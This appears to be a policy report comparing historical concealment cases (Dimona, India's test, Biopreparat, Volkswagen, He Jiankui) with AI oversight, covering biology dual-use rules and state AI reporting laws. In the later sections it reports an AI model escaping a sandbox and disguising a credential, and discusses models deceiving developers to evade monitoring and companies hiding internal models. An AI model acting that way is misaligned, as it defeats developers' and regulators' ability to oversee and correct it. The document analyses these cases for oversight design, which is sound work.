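In 1955 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, began a secret study of whether the country could develop nuclear explosives. He put Shimon Peres, a defence official, in charge. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement for France to supply a large reactor that could produce plutonium, and work started near Dimona, in the Negev desert. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) uses declassified documents to trace how American officials found out.

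Israel needed above all to deceive the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and would probably have pressed France to stop the project or accept inspections. Israel planned to camouflage the project with a small research reactor that an American company was building openly at Nachal Soreq. The best-known cover story came later, in September 1960, when someone on a helicopter tour with the American ambassador asked about the building site and Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury official, said it was a textile plant. That December he called this "our story at the time", but in 2015 he said he had made it up on the spot.

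Many people knew at least part of the truth, including French officials and workers, senior staff at Israel's Treasury, and the Norwegian and British officials who arranged a sale of 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed. American officials had clues but did not follow them up. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned an "experimental" reactor to a diplomat, and intelligence staff assumed he meant the one at Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water, but senior officials did not see the memo about it until December 1960.

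The discovery came in July 1960, when an employee of the company behind the Soreq reactor repeated what an Israeli oil executive had told him. By December, American intelligence agencies had concluded that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

Ben-Gurion then told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor. President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections, according to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. But Israel told visiting American inspectors the same thing for years, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes a secret six-storey underground plant for extracting plutonium. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that such a plant was complete or nearly so, according to the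 James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. President Nixon eventually accepted Israel's nuclear status on condition that it stayed secret.

Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if the United States had discovered it a year or two earlier, when pressure on France and Norway could still have stopped it. This is plausible, because Israel could not have built the reactor alone then. But when American officials found out, they avoided a confrontation with an ally and apparently never withheld aid. Cohen and Burr also leave open whether President Eisenhower had chosen to ignore the project. If officials had discovered it earlier, they might only have asked questions sooner.

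### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, with the force of about 8,000 tons of TNT, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase had some basis at the time because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, though the same device could also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work, admitted in 1997 that "the Pokhran test was a bomb" (quoted in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2001).

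Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told scientists in September 1972 that they could build India's nuclear device. According to The Wire, she gave final approval in early 1974, overruling two of her closest advisers. ThePrint's *Two IAF pilots were privy to India’s top secret when Buddha smiled* recounts that only a few scientists and some army leaders knew about it.

India mainly had to hide its test preparations from Canada and the United States, which supported its civilian nuclear programme and could withdraw their help. Documents from the National Security Archive (2006) show that American agencies had monitored Indian nuclear work long before the test. They still missed the preparations, partly because they were not looking for signs of a test, according to an official review described in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*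 (2011). One American representative in India became suspicious in spring 1973, after Ramanna refused him access to a laboratory for an experiment that Indian authorities had already approved.

India ended the secrecy itself by announcing the test. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty under that treaty to give notice. The United States still considered the test a violation of Atoms for Peace, its programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and imposed sanctions, according to the Nuclear Museum. Canada withdrew its support. Supplier countries tightened their export rules and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed changing American law to allow full nuclear cooperation with India, and in 2008 the group granted India a waiver. The test led to 34 years of restricted trade, but India never had to give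 up the capability.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, broke it for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. The institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

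The Soviet government had to deceive the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention about its weapons programme, and it did so even though many people worked on it. Biopreparat, one part of the programme, alone had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, but officials did not admit the cause until the 1990s.

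Defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. In March 1990 the British and American governments jointly asked the Soviet leadership to end it, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Soviet leaders debated the cover-up and rebuffed the protests, as History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, also defected in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

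The collapse of the Soviet Union probably did more to shrink its biological weapons programme than exposure did, since more than half of Biopreparat's scientists left after 1991. President Yeltsin's government acknowledged the programme and promised in 1992 to end it. Russia later went back to denying that it had ever existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspectors, and its members have never agreed to add any.

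### Volkswagen's emissions software

Of these cases, Volkswagen most closely resembles an AI developer, because it was a private company that hid something in software. It admitted the details in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the American market, and managers realised that the engine could not both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the official test, in which a car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers. The cars met the limits during the test but sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount on the road.

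Volkswagen marketed the cars as "clean diesel" and deceived federal and Californian regulators, who would otherwise have blocked their sale. Nobody has published a full count of those who knew, but they included at least six supervisors, engineers at Volkswagen and Audi, and employees of an outside contractor.

Some of the engineers objected in autumn 2006. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road. Two supervisors who learned of this told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software. The engineers then refined the software by adding a check on whether the steering wheel was turning, because a car being tested on rollers is not steered. Volkswagen installed the change in customers' cars and presented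 it as an improvement.

Researchers at West Virginia University, not the objectors, exposed the scheme by measuring exhaust on the road. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014 and spent the next 17 months giving regulators false explanations and offering supposed fixes. The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later. Around that time about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

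Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks. The Department of Justice indicted six executives and employees, and the company had to accept an outside monitor for at least three years. The European Union, which had already been preparing on-road emissions tests, began requiring them for new models in 2017.

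### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

From 2016 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, planned to create babies with an altered CCR5 gene, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He presented the work as properly approved fertility treatment. A court found that he forged documents to get past ethical review and gave false information to doctors, who unknowingly implanted edited embryos into two women, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. Investigators also said that he raised the money himself, recruited staff privately and forged blood tests to get round a ban on assisted reproduction for people with HIV, MyJoyOnline reports. The court convicted three people, though others may have known part of the plan.

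MIT Technology Review revealed He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment in November 2018. He would probably have announced it himself before long, because he wanted fame and needed secrecy only until the first babies were born.

Most experts condemned the work, and the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000, according to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China’s ‘gene-edited babies’ trial*. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Authorities barred all three for life from assisted-reproduction work, VICE News reports. Three children had been born by the time of the verdict. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to make implanting gene-edited embryos a specific offence.

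Each interval in the table below starts at the first dated decision, except Biopreparat's, which starts when the convention took effect.

| Case | Time to exposure | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dimona | About 5 years | Israel kept its nuclear capability, with American acceptance |
| India's test | 1.7 years, ended by India's own announcement | India kept its capability and faced export controls until the 2008 waiver |
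| Biopreparat | 14.6 years, to the first defection | The programme shrank after 1991, and Russia now denies that it existed |
| Volkswagen | About 9 years | The company pleaded guilty, and the scandal cost it about $21 billion |
| He Jiankui | 2 to 3 years | He went to prison, and China created a new criminal offence |

### How often hiding succeeds

The political scientist Vipin Narang has counted how often governments succeed in building nuclear weapons secretly. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) studied how states pursue the bomb, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked why they want it. He identified four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. He developed the idea in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*, which Shaw (2022) and Switzer (2024) reviewed.

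Narang predicts a state's nuclear strategy from a series of questions about its position. A state with no acute security threat *hedges*, developing useful technology but stopping short of a weapon. A threatened state also hedges if a great power has formally promised to defend it, as with Japan, or if its politicians cannot agree to build a bomb, as in Sweden. Any other state pursues a weapon. It *sprints* openly if it is too strong for anyone to stop, like the United States and the Soviet Union. A weaker state looks for *sheltered pursuit*, in which a major power tolerates the programme because that power needs the state for something else. If it finds no such protector, it *hides*, accepting slower progress in return for secrecy.

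States that pursue nuclear weapons in secret usually fail. Switzer reports that ten tried and only South Africa, under apartheid, succeeded. Syria came close. Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that its secret reactor was within weeks of completion when Israeli jets bombed it in 2007. The three states that had a protector, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all obtained nuclear weapons. Narang still expects most future attempts to be secret, because few of the states that might try could build weapons openly and quickly or find a protector.

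Israel is a slightly odd member of the sheltered group, because it hid Dimona from the United States in the project's first years and only later relied on American tolerance. The success rates, three out of three for sheltered programmes and one out of ten for hidden ones, also exaggerate how much the strategy matters. States hide their programmes when they are weak and lack allies, and such states would struggle to build a bomb by any method.

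Both reviewers also criticise Narang's theory. Switzer considers it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model, partly because Narang starts with states that want nuclear weapons for their security and then asks whether they face a threat. Shaw objects that Narang leaves out the many states that never seriously considered the bomb. These are good objections to his explanation of which strategy a state chooses, but they do little to undermine his count of the states that hid their programmes.

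Another weakness of the count is that it omits any state whose secret programme succeeded and stayed secret. Two such states would raise the success rate from 1 in 10 to 3 in 12, or 25%, and five would raise it to 6 in 15, or 40%. There are probably very few such states for nuclear weapons, because a programme needs large plants and rare materials, and a weapon deters only enemies who suspect that it exists. Even South Africa announced its programme in 1993, after dismantling its bombs. Some governments may have started secret programmes and quietly dropped them, and including those would lower the success rate.

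This selection problem is much worse for the five cases in the table. They are famous because they were exposed, so they cannot show how often concealment fails. The times to exposure are misleading for the same reason. A company that began a similar fraud in 2006 and has still not been caught would have kept its secret for 20 years, but it would not be in the table. The typical secret may last longer than those in the table.

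### Why the outcomes differed

Whether exposure stopped these projects depended on how much power the discoverers had over them and whether they had reasons not to use it. By their own estimate, American officials learned about Dimona before it had produced any plutonium, but Israel still finished it. Regulators who learned about Volkswagen's software could refuse to approve the company's next cars, and they had no alliance to protect. He Jiankui had even less protection, since he was one scientist facing a provincial investigation and a criminal court.

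Whether the result could be undone mattered less. Volkswagen could repair or buy back its cars, but nobody could undo India's nuclear test or the births of the edited children. Governments still responded to both with stricter rules, which is evidence against the idea that governments cannot regulate something once it has been done. The rules did not restore the earlier situation, however. India kept what it had learned, and the new export controls also restricted countries that had not conducted tests.

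### How far the cases apply to AI

Frontier AI developers are private companies, which makes concealment riskier for them than for a government. Courts can order them to produce documents, which no court could have made the Soviet leadership do, and prosecutors can charge their managers. A company might still find something like sheltered pursuit. A government that wanted a developer's models for its armed forces, or feared falling behind a foreign rival, might overlook conduct it would otherwise punish. The five cases make this a reasonable worry, but they are not evidence that any government is doing it.

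Concealment is easier without an inspection regime. Volkswagen needed a certificate for every model year, so it had to lie repeatedly to officials, and those lies later contributed to its conviction. In most places an AI developer needs no approval to use a model internally, so it can stay silent without deceiving anyone. Its work is then undisclosed rather than covert, and there may be no offence to prosecute. Inspections would help only if inspectors could see everything that mattered, which the Americans who visited Dimona could not; they left with the official account.

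Software is easy to hide because it takes up almost no space and leaves no radioactive traces. American regulators approved Volkswagen's cars for years without finding the code that defeated their tests. The university researchers caught the cheating because outsiders could measure the cars' exhaust. A model used internally may produce nothing that outsiders can measure unless it acts outside the company, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did when it posted its work on GitHub. Secrecy is also fragile, because one employee can copy a whole model. But anyone who steals the weights has strong reason to keep quiet, so the public may not learn about the model even then.

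Data centres are hard to conceal because they are large and use a great deal of electricity, but seeing a site may not reveal its purpose. Military attachés photographed the reactor dome at Dimona in 1960, yet officials still needed other evidence to learn what the site was for. A data centre is harder to interpret than a reactor because the same chips can serve customers or train an unannounced model. Later detection methods may reduce this difficulty.

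AI researchers often change employers, and they can speak to a journalist without fleeing the country. Even a small chance that each person talks can make a secret hard to keep. If 100 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the secret has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of lasting one year and a 5% chance of lasting three. Biopreparat kept its secret far better than this. For 1,000 people to have even a 50% chance of keeping a secret for 14.6 years, each could have only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of revealing it in any year. Soviet scientists had strong reasons to fear talking, which few AI researchers share. But Volkswagen's engineers did not live under a dictatorship and still kept quiet for years. AI staff may also stay silent out of loyalty, for money or because of a confidentiality agreement.

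The greatest advantage for an AI developer with something to hide is that it would not need to keep the secret for long. The shortest secret in the table lasted 20 months, whereas OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. In the calculation above, the same 100 people would have a 61% chance of keeping a secret for six months. A developer that sells its models normally has to reveal them eventually, just as India and He needed an audience. But it could keep a model secret permanently if the model's main use was to speed up the company's own research. Even a successful investigation might come too late to matter. American regulators took 17 months after the first road-test results to get an admission from Volkswagen, and in that time an AI developer could have replaced the model under investigation more than once.

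## Rules for dual-use research in biology and their use for AI

Biology has rules for dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The rules are meant to ensure that someone reviews a dangerous experiment before anyone carries it out. By contrast, American officials reached Dimona, and regulators caught Volkswagen, only after the work was well under way.

### From the Fink report to the 2017 framework

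In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before being carried out. They included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, help it spread or let it infect new hosts. The Fink report proposed that universities' existing biosafety committees do the first review, and that scientists and journals decide for themselves what to publish.

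The government had no general review policy in 2011, when a dispute broke out over research on H5N1 bird flu. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those with known infections. The experiments were already finished, so only publication was left to decide. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods, then withdrew most of its objections after the teams revised their papers. Both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily halted this kind of work until January 2013.

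The dispute, along with unrelated accidents at government laboratories, led the White House to pause funding in October 2014 for some "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions with projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

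The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review framework. NIH and other funding agencies in the department had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a departmental panel, which weighed the risks against the benefits and advised on funding. HHS was the only department to set up such a review, although the White House guidance behind it was meant for every agency that funded this research.

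### Three reviews in five years

By January 2023 the department had reviewed three proposals under the framework, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Such small numbers could mean that there is little dangerous research to oversee, as supporters of the existing rules argue, or that NIH referred too few projects. GAO found that the framework never defined "reasonably anticipated", which makes the second explanation plausible. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because, according to the Congressional Research Service, HHS did not publish the panel's assessments or how many proposals researchers withdrew after referral. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently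 disclose how it weighed risks or how many projects involved such pathogens.

Whether US oversight rules applied to a coronavirus study in Wuhan depended on the meaning of "enhanced." Researchers funded by NIH put spike proteins, which help a virus enter cells, from eight coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered the study and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied. Both sides agreed on what the researchers had done, so more disclosure would not have settled the argument.

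A wider definition could also cover harmless research, such as giving organisms new abilities for work on energy or cleaning up pollution. The Congressional Research Service warns that a narrow definition may have little effect, and that people could interpret a definition to exclude their own research from a policy.

The framework also did not cover privately funded work. In 2023, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens was in the private sector. He Jiankui raised his own money for his gene-editing experiment, so a threat to withdraw federal grants would have done little to deter him.

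### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy with two levels of review. Research on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins would need approval from the researcher's institution and the funding agency. If the agency belonged to a department, work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen would also need departmental review. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

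The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The deadlines passed without any, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The United States Government (2026) finally issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 policy and the earlier ones, and set out the following procedure:

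1. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher compares the project with a list of seven outcomes and attests in writing whether it could produce any of them. According to Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, most of the seven appeared in the Fink report.
2. If the project might produce one, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution compare its risks and benefits.
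3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays within the rules.
4. An independent body serving the whole government examines the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the committee checks the work at least once a year. A researcher who finds that the work may have become prohibited must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours.

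The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" research, defined as research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes. "Potential" dangerous research can still receive funding if the independent body confirms that it does not meet this definition. Reviewers may weigh medical benefits when they classify a project, but Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that a safety plan cannot make a project eligible for funding if it meets the definition.

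Researchers still classify their own work first, but the new policy adds checks. An official at each institution certifies applications, and the agency looks for projects that researchers missed. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, so someone who wrongly answers "no" once has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit that year. The penalty can include losing federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

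The independent body must publish its recommendations annually, leaving out sensitive details. The policy suggests, but does not require, that journal editors review papers on such research more strictly.

Lipsitch thinks the policy's effect could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the policy will shut down research needed for future outbreaks. Whether these worries prove justified depends on how agencies interpret phrases such as "substantial risk". Agencies' guidance to institutions was due by 17 November, but a week later Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for it in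 *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had flagged under the 2025 order were to stay paused until its own requirements were ready.

The gap for private laboratories remains. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must now report similar work that others pay for, but institutions without that funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedure. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. In November, Jones Day (2026) still described government action on private research as something a working group would explore.

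### A company tests a model's knowledge of biology

Suppose a company called Ellery wants to know the most its unreleased frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff plan to remove the model's refusals, train it on biology problems for a month, and ask virologists to score its advice, all with the company's own money. The study would resemble OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, but with Ellery's most capable model.

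The 2026 policy would not cover this project even if a federal agency paid for it, because it generally excludes purely computational research unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list of concern. The policy would apply if a federally funded laboratory proposed to create a dangerous organism that the model had designed. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not prohibit using AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes. A review of Ellery's test would therefore need new rules.

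The list that triggers the biology rules describes changes to organisms, so an AI version would have to list abilities instead. One could be the ability to give a novice meaningful help, as in OpenAI's "High" level for biology. Ellery's project would qualify before it started, because staff are deliberately looking for this ability.

Copying the 2026 policy exactly would then forbid the test. Such a ban makes more sense for a virus than for a model. If virologists decide against an experiment, the altered virus is usually never made, whereas much of the ability Ellery wants to measure may already be in its model. Cancelling the test would leave the company with the same model, knowing less about what it can do. The extra training could still make the model more dangerous. The 2017 framework would suit this case better because it allowed reviewers to approve dangerous work when they judged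 the benefits large enough.

Ellery's project leader could make the first attestation, and a committee could examine the plan. Biology's rule against conflicts of interest would exclude most of Ellery's staff if they own shares in the company, so the committee would need outsiders. A public body such as AISI could provide the independent review, though its July incident shows that expert evaluators also need someone to check their containment.

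The reviewers would ask what decision the result will inform and whether a weaker model could answer the question. Some ethicists apply a similar test to gain-of-function research, accepting it only if safer methods cannot offer the same public health benefit. Reviewers would also check who could copy the weights. They would set a score at which staff must stop training and report, as a virologist must when an experiment becomes more dangerous than planned.

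**Power to refuse.** In biology the funding agency can withhold money, but Ellery has no grant, so a regulator would need legal authority over the test itself. The Federal Select Agent Program is a precedent. It regulates anyone who possesses certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, whoever pays for the work. In 2023 it had 226 organisations and 8,599 people on its register. The HHS inspector general can fine those who break its rules.

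A similar law could require Ellery to register before it makes a no-refusals version of a powerful model. This law would be harder to enforce than the pathogen rules, because model weights are easy to copy and hide. Officials can also list a pathogen by name, but they may not know which models to list until someone has tested them.

Ellery could publish the model's overall score, a comparison with human experts and other models, the reviewers' conclusion and the safeguards it used. It should withhold the weights, the problems used in training and any answers that would help an attacker, much as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Outsiders could not then repeat the test to check Ellery's result, so the company would have to let a few trusted evaluators do so in private.

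The H5N1 dispute is a good reason to agree on a publication plan before the work begins. The journals' advisers had to judge two papers that were already finished, whereas Ellery's reviewers could make the plan a condition of approval. HHS failed to show how its framework was working, and the reviewers could avoid the same failure by publishing a yearly count of the tests they approved, changed and refused.

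### Why the procedure may not transfer

Ellery's test is an easy case because its purpose is clear. Most frontier models are general-purpose, and a company that trains one to write software may also improve its abilities in biology. Under the 2026 policy, a project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a harmful outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". Applied to AI, that wording could cover nearly every frontier training run, and reviewers would have little evidence to judge by before training finished. They could review each deliberate attempt to raise a dangerous ability and require tests at set points in ordinary training. A company could still reach the same ability by accident, and reviewers would learn of it only from the next test.

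Biology's review timelines are also hard to fit to the pace of AI development. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview six weeks after staff first received it, while the body that reviews biology research has 90 days for its part of the review alone. That body must have an expedited procedure of 30 days or less, but only for emergencies and critical national-security work. Reviewers of AI research could save time by approving a company's standard test procedure once and then examining only the changes. This would work poorly if the company kept adding tools or data, because small changes add up.

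Private companies pay for most frontier AI work, so governments would have to enforce similar rules through contracts instead of grants. Under the 2026 policy, ignoring its standards may affect a private laboratory's eligibility for federal contracts, and a government could make the same threat to AI companies that sell to it. A company with few government customers could ignore the threat. Strict national rules could also push research abroad, a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises for biology.

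Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 contain parts of what an AI review would need. The Risky Research Review Act would create a board to make the final decision, by vote, on whether agencies may fund high-risk biology. The AI evaluation bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would give officials access to models but could only ban deployment. Neither bill would let anyone stop Ellery's test. A law combining the board's power to refuse with the officials' access to models could let someone stop it, but would also make the government responsible for protecting some very dangerous files.

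NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy published in August, would extend the agency's oversight to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. A similar approach to AI would reduce the burden on most experiments and let reviewers concentrate on projects like Ellery's, but someone would still have to judge each project's risk. If developers did this themselves, regulators would face the problem GAO found in biology, where three reviews in five years could mean either that dangerous projects were rare or that few people reported them.

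Another approach is to control the step between a model's advice and a living organism. From July 2027, researchers with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Screening could catch a dangerous order even if nobody knew about the model that helped to write it. But the rule does not bind privately funded buyers, so it has the same gap as the review of experiments. Screening also does not protect against a model whose main danger is hacking, because a hacker does not need to order anything from a laboratory supplier.

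## What developers disclose and what outsiders can detect

Oversight in biology relies on researchers to report their own risky work. Regulators who rely on AI developers in the same way can have someone check the reports or look for evidence that the developers do not control.

### Who reads the reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on their internal use of frontier models. The EU asks for similar information from companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models.

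| Rules | Who receives the reports | Who checks them | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No independent body | Safety frameworks, transparency reports on deployed models and, from 2027, yearly incident totals |
| RAISE (New York), from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No independent body | Much the same, plus a list of registered developers; incident totals start in 2028 |
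| Illinois's Act, from 2027 | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| EU code of practice | The European AI Office | The AI Office, which can ask for more information and evaluate models | Summaries, where publication would help to assess or reduce a serious risk |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The legislature's stated reason was that releasing such documents could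 threaten public safety. That is a reasonable concern, since a good risk assessment might describe how a model had got past its monitors.

The law requires officials to review incident reports and lets them pass these to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no similar provisions for the summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the office also receives only the developer's conclusions, not the test data behind them.

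New York's law is a little stronger on both points. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also write its own rules, so it could in principle ask for more detail.

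RAISE also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) lists what they must file: their names and addresses, their main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. Officials would use the register mainly to find out whom to ask. Developers must renew the statement every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. A developer that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

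The EU code requires a company to produce a safety framework, which covers its general approach, and a report on each model. The model report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. However, Kwon and Casper note that this report is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is the general framework, which might not mention that model.

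### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois went further than the other states by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins finds no such duty in California's or New York's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. According to a fact sheet by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

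A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The audit could reveal that staff skipped a promised test before using a model internally. It might not reveal that the framework was too weak, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The audits are also yearly, and models can be developed faster than that. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, so a company could train a model, use it to build the next one and retire it between two audits. The auditor could still examine the records afterwards if the company kept them.

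### When an incident counts

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while the other two allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on severity.

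The definition matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
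- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour do not count.

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report that someone had stolen a copy of its model's weights if nobody was hurt, even if the model was the most capable in the world. Officials would hear about the theft only if the developer chose to tell them or the thief used the model to do serious harm.

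The incident in which OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped a sandbox and disguised a credential is harder to classify. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Disguising the credential looks like deception to get around a control, but the model openly described what it was doing, and OpenAI could argue that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the sandbox escape. If the incident had met the definition, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 15 days of discovering it.

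The reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can lawfully report an incident long after it happens. New York's rule is stricter because its 72-hour period can also start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Warnings like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in might start that period, but only if the underlying event met the definition of an incident.

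The public will learn little about individual incidents. According to CalMatters (2025), officials can share incident reports with California's legislators and governor, but even those copies may lack details that companies call trade secrets. Everyone else gets an annual report with anonymised totals, the first due on 1 January 2027. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened or that nothing met the definition of an incident.

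California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to report an incident or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine would have paid for about half an hour of its computing. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. The written record is probably a larger deterrent than these fines, because an employee, rival or prosecutor could later compare a company's statements with its internal files, as prosecutors did with Volkswagen.

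### What companies choose to publish

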